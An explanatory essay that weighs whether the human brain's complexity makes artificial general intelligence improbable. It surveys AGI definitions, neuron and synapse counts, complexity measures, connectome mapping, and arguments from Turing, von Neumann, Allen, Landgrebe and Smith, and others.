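# Does the human brain's complexity make artificial general intelligence improbable, and does pride bias the forecasts?

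## The argument and its terms

People often call the human brain the most complex object in the known universe. Many of them conclude from this that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, must be improbable, very far off, or impossible. Critics think this argument is weak, and some suspect that pride in human thought makes it persuasive.

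The saying is common among neuroscientists. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (30 April 2025), Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle called the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe". In an earlier interview, Horgan's *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity and the Quest to Crack Consciousness*, he had applied the same description to the mammalian cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Mice have a cerebral cortex too, so the superlative doesn't easily explain why human intelligence in particular is hard to match.

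Nobody can confirm that the human brain is the most complex object in the universe. The complexity scientist Solé (2026) points out in *The most complex object in the universe* that people have yet to find another civilisation, so they don't know whether the human brain is unique. But the argument about machines can start from the weaker claim that the brain is "one of the most complex objects", the wording used in Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025).

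### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and sends them on. When its inputs excite it enough, an electrical pulse runs down a long fibre called the axon. The branches at the axon's end then release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a junction called a synapse and excite or quieten the next neuron. The brain learns in large part by strengthening and weakening these connections.

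A neuron's signals carry more than "on" or "off". The science historian Matthew Cobb gave Quanta Magazine the example of a maggot neuron that responds when the body stretches. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the maggot stretches, so its firing rate conveys the size of the stretch to the rest of the nervous system.

The usual figures for a human brain are 86 billion neurons, roughly 100 trillion synapses and a power draw of about 20 watts, around twice that of an LED bulb. Solé calculates that the brain has almost five hundred times as many connections as a large AI processor has transistors. The comparison is imperfect, as he acknowledges. A synapse and a transistor do different jobs, and AI companies run far more than five hundred processors together.

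These numbers are less certain than their constant repetition suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the neuron count to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men. Four brains give only a rough average, and he calculated that the data support any figure between about 73 and 99 billion. The only other total count he could find, from five elderly women, gives an average between 61 and 73 billion, and he found no clear explanation for the gap. The synapse total is even less certain because researchers calculate it from other averages. According to *On human nanoscale synaptome*, they multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halve the result to avoid counting each synapse from both ends. Any error in the neuron count therefore carries over to the synapse total. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts the brain's power use at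 15 to 25 watts.

None of this uncertainty hurts the complexity argument. A brain with 61 billion neurons would still be an extraordinarily complicated thing.

### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI matters a good deal more, because the definitions now in use disagree about which machines would qualify.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, mathematics and visual processing, drawn from the model of human cognition behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The test excludes physical skills and specialised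 professional know-how because it is meant to measure mental ability rather than the economic value of an AI's work.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

A machine could meet either definition and fail the other. A system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten abilities would score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it would still be worse than surgeons at surgery and tax lawyers at tax law, so it might not outperform people at most paid work. A system that beat professionals at most jobs but retained nothing new from one week to the next could never score above 90% on the ten abilities. It could still satisfy the Charter, provided most jobs turn out not to need that kind of memory.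 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, imagines a more extreme case in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, in which engineers replace every job one at a time, each with its own narrow program. This would transform the economy without any single machine being general.

Researchers at Google DeepMind use a different standard and grade AGI in levels, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*. A "competent" AGI beats the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In the 2025 update of their paper, the researchers held that AI had reached only the lower, "emerging" level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as a standard altogether, arguing that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way.

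Opinions differ widely on whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester classes Astra as an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society considers the published evidence insufficient. Marcus replied that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026). Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

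These people were looking at much the same test results. One result came from ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

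The claim that AGI is far off may already be false on a loose definition, and is still an open question on a strict one. Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith use an even more demanding definition. They take advocates of AGI to be promising machines with consciousness, emotions, a will and moral thinking as well as reasoning. The more of human mental life a definition includes, the more plausible it is that building AGI would require copying the brain.

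### The argument in steps

Written out, the complexity argument usually runs like this:

1. The human brain is among the most complex systems known.
2. The brain's complexity is what gives people general intelligence.
3. Engineers cannot build anything of comparable complexity.
4. Therefore engineers cannot build AGI.

The word "cannot" covers three different claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

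Some people who call AGI improbable mean that engineers cannot build it for a very long time. This delay version is a forecast, which can be stronger or weaker. It allows that AGI may arrive eventually, and evidence about the pace of progress bears on it directly.

Others mean that engineers cannot build what nobody understands (the understanding version). In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), twelve neuroscientists considered the question, and most suggested that a complete understanding may stay out of reach forever. One said this was because nobody can currently imagine the brain's complexity. They were discussing the prospects of neuroscience, however, so their view counts against artificial general intelligence only if building it requires the understanding that scientists lack. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who funded the institute where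 Koch works, combined this version with the delay version. He thought human-level machine intelligence unlikely this century, partly because it would require a scientifically deep understanding of cognition.

The most ambitious version of the argument holds that AGI is impossible in principle, so no amount of time or study will help. Landgrebe and Smith make this case most fully in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that building an AGI would require emulating the human nervous system in software, and that an emulation requires a mathematical model able to predict the system's behaviour. They say no such model is possible for "complex" systems, a technical term for systems of many interacting parts that are out of equilibrium, depend on context and resist exact modelling. Since the human nervous system is one of these, they conclude that AGI is impossible, and they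 compare the hope of building one to the hope of building a perpetual motion machine. They accept that their argument rules out much more than human-level machines, including any engineered system with the general intelligence of a crow.

The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski draws a similar conclusion from chemistry. In *The brain is not a computer*, she argues that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow-acting and too entangled with the whole body to reduce to the yes-or-no logic of computing. Her main subject is consciousness, so her argument applies to AGI only if the definition of AGI includes consciousness, which neither of the two definitions above does.

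All three versions leave out the same premise, that AGI must reproduce the brain's complexity. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise in the list is true, because nothing in the list connects the brain's complexity to what a machine would need. Most people who use the argument never state this premise, but Landgrebe and Smith do. Their second premise is that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system", and they devote parts of their book to rejecting the alternatives.

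"Reproduce" here can mean copying the brain's own mechanisms, as an emulation does, or matching its degree of complexity with different machinery. Requiring a copy makes the argument strong, but that requirement is hard to defend if there is more than one way to be intelligent. Requiring only the same degree of complexity is more modest, but the argument then needs a separate reason to think that engineers can't produce that much complexity in their own way.

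There is some reason to doubt even the modest requirement. Much of what the brain does has little to do with solving problems. It regulates temperature, blood pressure and heartbeat, and exchanges signals with the gut about hunger. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, reports that only 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the part that people usually associate with reasoning and language. Other regions may well contribute to thought, so the cortex's neuron count doesn't measure the complexity that general intelligence requires. But the complexity of the whole brain is at best an upper limit on it.

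The history of AI so far also counts against the claim that general intelligence requires a copy of the brain. Backpropagation, a method for working out which connections to adjust in a network of many layers, did not come directly from neuroscience, yet it became central to modern AI. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that these routes have led to particular abilities and may not lead to general ones, but the brain's complexity alone doesn't establish that current methods will fall short.

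### The charge of self-regard

Since Alan Turing in 1950, critics have suspected that people resist the idea of thinking machines because they are proud of human thought and want it to be special or hard to match. In their view, this pride makes a weak argument look convincing and leads people to forecast AGI later than the evidence warrants.

The charge of pride concerns the people who hold the belief and leaves open whether the belief is true. Someone may hope that machines will never match human thought and also be right that they won't. Finding out requires checking the premises, above all the missing one, and the result doesn't depend on who checks them or what they hope for. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of its origin. Likewise, if the complexity argument fails, that doesn't show that pride led anyone to accept it, since people accept bad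 arguments for many reasons. Evidence of pride has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on how people judge machines.

A forecaster's motive matters when there is no argument to check. Someone who gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2050 is often reporting a judgement, without a derivation that others could follow step by step. Other people then have to decide how far to trust the forecaster, and proof that pride had lowered the estimate would be a reason to raise it, though it wouldn't show by how much.

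Pride can bias forecasts in either direction. Landgrebe and Smith write in their foreword that AI researchers are "immensely proud of their amazing technical discoveries", and they think this pride helps explain why further progress looks almost limitless to so many people.

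## How complex the brain is

The first premise of the complexity argument is that the human brain is among the most complex systems known. "Complex" has several meanings that produce different rankings, so the claim that the brain is the most complex object known is neither true nor false until someone names a measure. Similarly, the biggest country is Russia by area and India by population.

### Counting parts

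The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts and connections, which for a brain usually means neurons and synapses. The elephant's brain has more neurons than the human brain. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the brain of one adult male African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average.

About 97.5% of those neurons were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement and contributes to thought. The researchers suspect that elephants need so many there to process signals from the trunk and the very low-pitched sounds they use to communicate. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human one but has only a third as many neurons.

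| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant (one animal) | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale (one animal) | 57 billion | 3.2 billion; an earlier study estimated 12.8 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale (ten animals) | – | 37.2 billion, disputed |

Counting only the cortex puts humans back ahead of elephants. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had previously proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together best tracks how clever a species is. The elephant has about three times the human number on that count too, and they concluded that human ability goes with the number in the cortex alone. They may well be right about intelligence. But if people choose a measure of complexity because it matches intelligence, the match isn't independent evidence for the argument's second premise,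 that complexity produces intelligence.

Some whales may have more neurons than humans even in the cortex. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. That is almost twice the human number. They counted about 200 neurons per whale, inside small frames placed on thin slices of tissue, and scaled up.

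Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, argue that studies of this kind sampled too little tissue and "grossly overestimated" the number of neurons in whales. They ground half a minke whale's brain into an even suspension, counted cell nuclei in samples, and doubled the result. This gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate for the species. They expect a pilot whale to have only about 3 billion, based on their data on related land mammals.

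The recount makes the pilot whale figure doubtful, but it covers only one animal, of a different species, and the figure of 3 billion is a prediction. Herculano-Houzel, who also worked on the recount, has a stake in the result, because a whale with 37 billion cortical neurons would be strong evidence against her view that the number of cortical neurons predicts cognitive ability. Humans probably have more cortical neurons than any other animal studied so far, but this isn't settled.

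Counting the brain's parts also doesn't measure what each part does. John Horgan points out in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that the plastic model brain on a neuroscientist's desk has about as many molecules as a real one. He also describes an IBM simulation with roughly as many neurons as a cat's brain. Henry Markram, who ran a competing project with far more detailed neurons, called the simulation "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity".

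### The shortest description

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a high one, because they follow no pattern and the program has to contain nearly the whole list.

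Random noise therefore gets the highest score. A list of which neuron each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses leads to would fill roughly 460 terabytes, since picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits. Two dozen 20-terabyte hard drives full of random digits would score at least as high. A fuller description, with the strength of every synapse and the shape of every cell, would be longer, but more drives of random digits would match that too.

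A list of the brain's connections overstates the Kolmogorov complexity of its wiring (the length of the shortest program that could reproduce it), because the wiring has regularities that a program could exploit. The genome that guides the brain's growth is much shorter than the list. Scrambling a person's synapses at random would raise the wiring's Kolmogorov complexity by destroying those regularities, but it would also kill the person.

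A brain's Kolmogorov complexity also depends on how detailed the description is. In an atom-by-atom description, the random motion of molecules takes up most of the space, so a pot of soup that weighs as much as a brain would score about as high. No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object, and compressing a description gives only an upper limit on the true value.

### Specialised parts that work together

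A measure better suited to brains should give low scores to both noise and simple repetition. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed such a measure, neural complexity, in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They started from the observation that brain areas specialise in different things but act together when an animal perceives or does something.

Their measure relies on mutual information, which is how much someone learns about one thing by seeing another. Take a system of *n* parts and pick a group of *k* of them. Work out the mutual information between the group and everything outside it, then average over all possible groups of that size. Repeat this for every size up to half the system and add up the averages:

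$$C_N = \sum_{k=1}^{n/2} \langle MI(X_k;\ X - X_k) \rangle$$

Here *X* is the whole system, *X<sub>k</sub>* is a group of *k* parts, *MI* is mutual information, and the angle brackets stand for the average.

The score is zero for a crowd in which everyone talks about something unrelated, because listening to one group reveals nothing about the others. It is low for a crowd chanting the same slogan, because hearing one voice is enough to know what everyone is saying, and hearing fifty adds nothing. It is high for an orchestra, because the players have different parts but follow one another, so a listener learns more about the rest from each additional player.

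When Tononi and colleagues simulated areas of the cortex, they found high complexity scores for wiring patterns that real cortex has, including dense connections, tightly linked local groups, and pairs of areas that send signals in both directions. This is a good reason to think brains are complex in a sense that noise isn't. It doesn't show that the human brain is the most complex, because the cortices of other mammals share these patterns.

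Nobody can calculate the exact score for a real human brain either. A system of thirty parts can be divided in two in more than half a billion ways, and each extra part doubles the number. Researchers therefore have to group neurons into regions, and the score depends partly on the grouping. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock note that neural complexity is one of a family of measures of the balance between specialisation and coordination, so researchers also have to choose a formula.

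### Imitating a single neuron

The measures so far treat the neuron as a simple part. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how simple a neuron is by measuring how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate it. These networks are layers of units that each add up their inputs and pass on a result.

Beniaguev and colleagues took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex, and fed it varied patterns of input through its simulated synapses. Then they trained neural networks to predict the cell's output. An accurate imitation required seven layers, or five to eight in the version published in 2021. They needed only a single unit to imitate a simplified textbook neuron, which just sums its inputs and fires at a threshold.

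Much of the difference came from NMDA receptors, which make a synapse's effect depend on the activity around it. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the Jerusalem research centre where the three work, puts the size of the imitation at 600 to 900 artificial units per neuron. Multiplying this by the brain's 86 billion neurons would be misleading, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few inputs. The network also imitated a computer model of a cell, which is simpler than a living one. The figure describes what a neuron could compute, and ELSC leaves the question of how much of that ability the brain uses to future work.

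The result shows that counting neurons understates the brain's complexity. But it does not support human uniqueness, since the modelled cell came from a rat. The size of an imitation also depends on the parts used to build it. A neural network needs a great many units to multiply long numbers reliably, while a calculator does it with a small chip. Some of those 600 to 900 units may reflect how poorly suited the artificial units are to imitating the cell.

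### Systems that contain brains

If adding parts can only increase complexity, a person is more complex than a human brain, because a person has a brain and the rest of the body. By the same reasoning, an economy of eight billion people is far more complex than any one person in it, because it contains all their brains and the contracts, prices and conversations that connect them.

Kolmogorov complexity gives the same ranking. A full description of the world economy would have to describe every brain in it, so it couldn't be much shorter than a description of any one of them. The comparison is harder with neural complexity, because the economy's score would depend on what people chose as its parts and how closely those parts' activities were related.

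A defender of the saying may object that an economy isn't a single object, or that the brain should be compared only with things of the same size. The human brain may well be the most complex thing of its size, but engineers don't have to make AGI that small. A machine that filled several buildings would still count as AGI under either of the main definitions, which concern what it can do.

The more modest premise, that the human brain is *among* the most complex systems known, holds under every measure here that distinguishes brains from noise. Elephant and whale brains belong in the same group, but elephants and whales don't do algebra or write contracts, so great complexity in these senses is not enough for human-level general intelligence. What sets humans apart must depend more on how their brains are organised, or on what people learn from one another.

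### How much of the brain people have mapped

Mapping nervous systems gives a more practical sense of the brain's complexity. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. The first complete one, published in 1986, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologist Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student at the laboratory that made it, recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team first hoped a computer would do the work. After about two years they abandoned that plan and traced the neurons by hand, with coloured markers on photographic prints.

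The next major advance was a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which the FlyWire consortium published in October 2024. It has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton added the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. That map has about 160,000 neurons.

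A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed on 3 September 2026. It has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to image a nervous system the size of a poppy seed. AI software then assembled the images, and experts checked and labelled the result.

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the map of the fly's nervous system "the largest brain map to date", which is true if complete maps are ranked by number of neurons. But Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that a project called MICrONS had already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 2025 and recorded 523 million synapses there. That is four times as many synapses as in the fly's whole nervous system.

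A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as a male fruit fly's. The MICrONS data take up 1.6 petabytes for about one cubic millimetre of brain, so a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about two million petabytes. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* notes that each map describes only one animal, and that researchers will need many more maps to learn how much individuals within a species differ.

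Even a perfect wiring map would leave out much of what a brain does. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* lists the electrical properties of the cells and the changing levels of neurotransmitters among the things missing. It also describes how, days after the male fly map came out, the developer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of the network to the video game DOOM. Light and colour on the screen became signals to the fly's visual neurons, and activity in certain cells made the player move, turn or shoot. But the map contained no instructions for playing DOOM, so the programmers had to decide which cells would trigger which command.

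Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, but they still can't predict from it alone what a worm will do next. The images used to map the wiring don't directly show how strong a synapse is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In a 2023 study, Princeton researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what they expected from the wiring, partly because of these drifting signals.

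Scientists struggle to predict the worm's nervous system even though it has only 302 neurons, so complexity can't be the main reason. They know how its parts connect but don't yet know enough about how each part behaves. People who think AGI requires understanding the brain can still fairly cite the worm, since a brain of 86 billion neurons will surely be harder to predict.

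## Whether builders must understand the brain

If scientists cannot predict even a roundworm's behavior, they are unlikely to fully explain the human brain soon. That matters for AGI only if engineers need such an explanation to build it. According to the understanding version of the complexity argument, they do, because people cannot build something they don't understand.

The claim that builders must understand the brain is false if taken literally. Parents produce human brains without knowing how brains work, and breeders produced dogs that herd sheep by instinct long before anyone knew about neurons or genes. But parents and breeders start with living cells that can already grow into a brain, and engineers don't.

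### Why understanding may stay out of reach

In *Emotional control*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2011) calls one form of the worry the "complexity conundrum". He supposes that greater intelligence requires a more complex brain. If so, the complexity a mind can grasp may always fall short of the complexity of its own brain. Becoming more intelligent wouldn't help, because the brain would also become more complex and harder to grasp. Gros offers no proof and calls the question "handwaving", but he speculates that the conundrum might partly explain why neuroscientists have struggled to find the brain's overall working principles.

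The conundrum is weaker if "grasp" doesn't mean that one person knows every detail. No single engineer could describe every part of a modern processor, but thousands each understand a piece and use software to check that the pieces work together. A meteorologist can also understand a storm without following each molecule of air.

Gros doesn't think the conundrum would stop people from building human-level AI. They could proceed by trial and error, for example with evolutionary algorithms, which vary candidate designs at random and keep the best. Or they could copy the brain by brute force, if that is feasible. He does think the conundrum would rule out a "singularity", a runaway process in which intelligent machines design ever more intelligent ones, because those machines wouldn't understand themselves either. This doesn't follow, because if people can reach human-level AI by trial and error,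 the machines can use trial and error too.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing gave an example of how hard it is to work out a mechanism from its behaviour. He was answering people who thought that humans can't be machines because nobody can find a complete set of laws for human behaviour. He replied that failing to find such laws doesn't prove there are none. His example was a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, the program returned another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried, and he seems to have thought that a thousand years wouldn't be enough.

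Testing every number wouldn't work either. There are about ten thousand trillion sixteen-digit numbers, and testing them all at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. A thousand years of testing would cover fewer than two in every million.

Later writers called this challenge Turing's Wager and applied it to the brain. They reasoned that if nobody can infer a tiny program from its behaviour, nobody will infer a detailed model of a brain within any practical time. But besides observing behaviour, neuroscientists can trace the brain's wiring, record from single cells and switch cells on and off, whereas people taking up Turing's challenge could see only the program's replies.

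The example also counts against the claim that builders must understand the brain. Turing wrote the program without much trouble, and only deciphering it was hard. An engineer who wanted a machine with equally baffling replies could write a new program without deciphering Turing's.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that a "complexity brake" slows brain science. They were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity around 2045. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They argue that each discovery uncovers more to explain, so scientists shouldn't expect their progress to speed up as computer chips have.

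AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and engineers could get that software in three ways:

- They could gain a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. Allen thought this unlikely by 2045 because brain science advances irregularly, through occasional discoveries that nobody can schedule.
- They could duplicate a brain from scans. He thought this unlikely too, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes the authors' comparison with a full diagram of a bird's anatomy, which isn't enough to simulate flight.
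- They could create something equivalent from scratch. He considered AI research far from this goal and thought the complexity brake would slow it as well.

Days after Allen's article, Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. The roundworm is evidence against him, at least for now, because researchers working on it lack exactly what Allen said they would. Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001.

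Allen's argument is weakest when applied to building AI from scratch. The complexity brake is a reason to expect slow progress in explaining something that already exists, but AI researchers mostly make things and test them. They can measure whether a new design does better without being able to explain why, so an increase in unexplained detail needn't slow them down. AI Impacts concluded that Allen had given too little support for anyone to evaluate his key claims, since slow progress towards a distant goal doesn't by itself show that a field will miss a particular date.

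### Making something more complicated than its maker

Some of these doubts rest on an older intuition that a maker must be more complicated than the thing it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann examined this intuition in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he argues that a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the second machine inside it, plus equipment to read and carry out the description, so the second machine should always be simpler. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their complexity has even increased.

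To show how this is possible, he designed a machine on paper that could copy itself. It has three parts:

1. A constructor builds whatever a set of instructions describes.
2. A copier duplicates any set of instructions.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the copied instructions inside the new machine.

If someone gives the machine instructions that describe the machine itself, it will build a second machine with its own copy of the instructions. The design avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions because the machine uses the same instructions twice, first as orders to follow and then as text to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

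A random change to a self-reproducing machine's instructions usually breaks the machine, but sometimes the altered machine still reproduces and also makes something new. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities".

This removes the objection in principle, but it doesn't give an engineer a method for building AGI. A more complicated product needs longer instructions, and something has to produce them, as mutation and natural selection do in nature.

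Engineers may be unable to write rules for visual recognition by hand. Von Neumann gave the example of a triangle, which people can recognise even when its sides are curved or have gaps, or when only some shading indicates it. A list of everything that counts as a triangle would keep growing and become unclear about borderline cases, and triangles are a tiny fraction of what people can recognise. He thought the simplest full description of how people see likenesses might be the wiring of the visual brain. If so, anyone who wants a machine to see as people do will have to give it suitable wiring without first describing in words what that wiring does.

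### Teaching a machine instead of writing it

Turing proposed letting the machine learn. He estimated that a computer would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write that much. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

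Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what happened inside the pupil, though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Earlier in the paper, he said he wanted to allow for machines that work even though their builders can't satisfactorily describe how.

Alan Turing proposed finding a good child machine by building one, seeing how well it learned, then changing it and trying again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

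Turing's own attempt taught a machine only a few things, by a method he admitted was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also noticed that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments learns slowly, because the amount of information it gets can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A teacher therefore also needs a richer way to communicate. Today's language models get most of their information by predicting each word of their training text and being corrected against the actual word.

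The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly separates a learning rule, the procedure by which a system changes with experience, from learned content, which is what the system retains. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he argues that builders need only the learning rule. Much of what makes an adult brain hard to understand is learned content, such as a language, the streets of a city and the faces of friends. A machine could acquire its own content from experience.

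The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT shows how much harder a model can be to understand than the code that produces it. About 600 lines of code define and train a small language model with 124 million learned numbers. A competent programmer can read the code in an afternoon, but nobody can explain in full from those numbers why the model picks one word over another.

So builders need to understand a learning rule and the kind of experience it requires. But the difficulty of understanding the adult brain is not evidence that its learning rule is equally hard to understand. That depends on how much of the brain's complexity comes from the rule and how much from what the brain has learned, which can be roughly checked using the size of the human genome.

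### The genome argument

A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA. Each can take one of four forms, so recording it takes two bits:

$$3.1 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6.2 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits} \approx 775 \text{ megabytes}$$

For the adult brain, a reasonable start is the strength of each synapse. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, examined synapses from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found that synapses there come in at least 26 distinguishable sizes, and size is a good guide to strength. Recording one of 26 sizes takes about 4.7 bits, so for 100 trillion synapses:

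$$10^{14} \times 4.7 \text{ bits} = 4.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ bits} \approx 59 \text{ terabytes}$$

This is about 76,000 times the size of the genome. It falls within Turing's 1950 range for the brain's storage, 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits, although he leaned towards the low end.

| What the record contains | Size |
|---|---|
| The human genome | 775 megabytes |
| The strength of every synapse | 59 terabytes |
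| The neuron that each synapse leads to | 460 terabytes |

The figures for the brain are rough, since they rely on rat tissue and an uncertain synapse count. But even if the true figures were a hundred times smaller, the genome couldn't contain a list of a person's synapses, so most of the detail in an adult brain must arise during growth and learning.

Kurzweil took the argument further in 2010. According to Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Kurzweil reasoned that the genome holds about 800 megabytes but is so repetitive that it compresses to about 50. He attributed half of that, 25 megabytes or about a million lines of code, to the brain. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

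If Kurzweil is even roughly right, Allen's complexity brake can't last forever, because a small inherited design contains a limited amount to discover. Despite his worries about the complexity conundrum, Gros similarly concluded from the small number of human genes that perhaps a few hundred working principles would be enough for a basic understanding of the brain.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador accepts that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but he doesn't conclude that a simple learning rule is enough. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he calls this limit a "genomic bottleneck" and argues that the genome must carry compact wiring rules instead. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider can hunt without lessons, so neither relies on experience alone. Zador thinks evolution, through these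 rules, provides much of what AI researchers expect learning to provide.

Byrnes gives learning a much larger share and estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns its content from scratch. If Zador is closer to the truth, builders will need a good starting structure as well as a good learning rule. Any such structure that people inherit through their DNA still has to fit into 775 megabytes.

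### Why a genome is not a blueprint

The biologist PZ Myers thought Kurzweil had misunderstood how brains develop. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," Myers wrote. A brain grows as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, and nobody can work out the result from the DNA.

He gave the example of the protein RHEB, which he estimated Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control how cells grow and multiply, and its effect depends on its interactions with several other proteins. Researchers learned this through experiments because they couldn't work it out from the sequence alone.

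Myers also cited protein folding as a barrier to simulating the brain, because nobody could yet work out a protein's folded shape from its sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins well. It learned to do this from known examples, so its developers could build it without fully understanding how proteins fold step by step.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette similarly writes in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* (2026) that the genome contains no map of the brain, even at the level of whole brain areas. It specifies proteins and constrains how the body develops.

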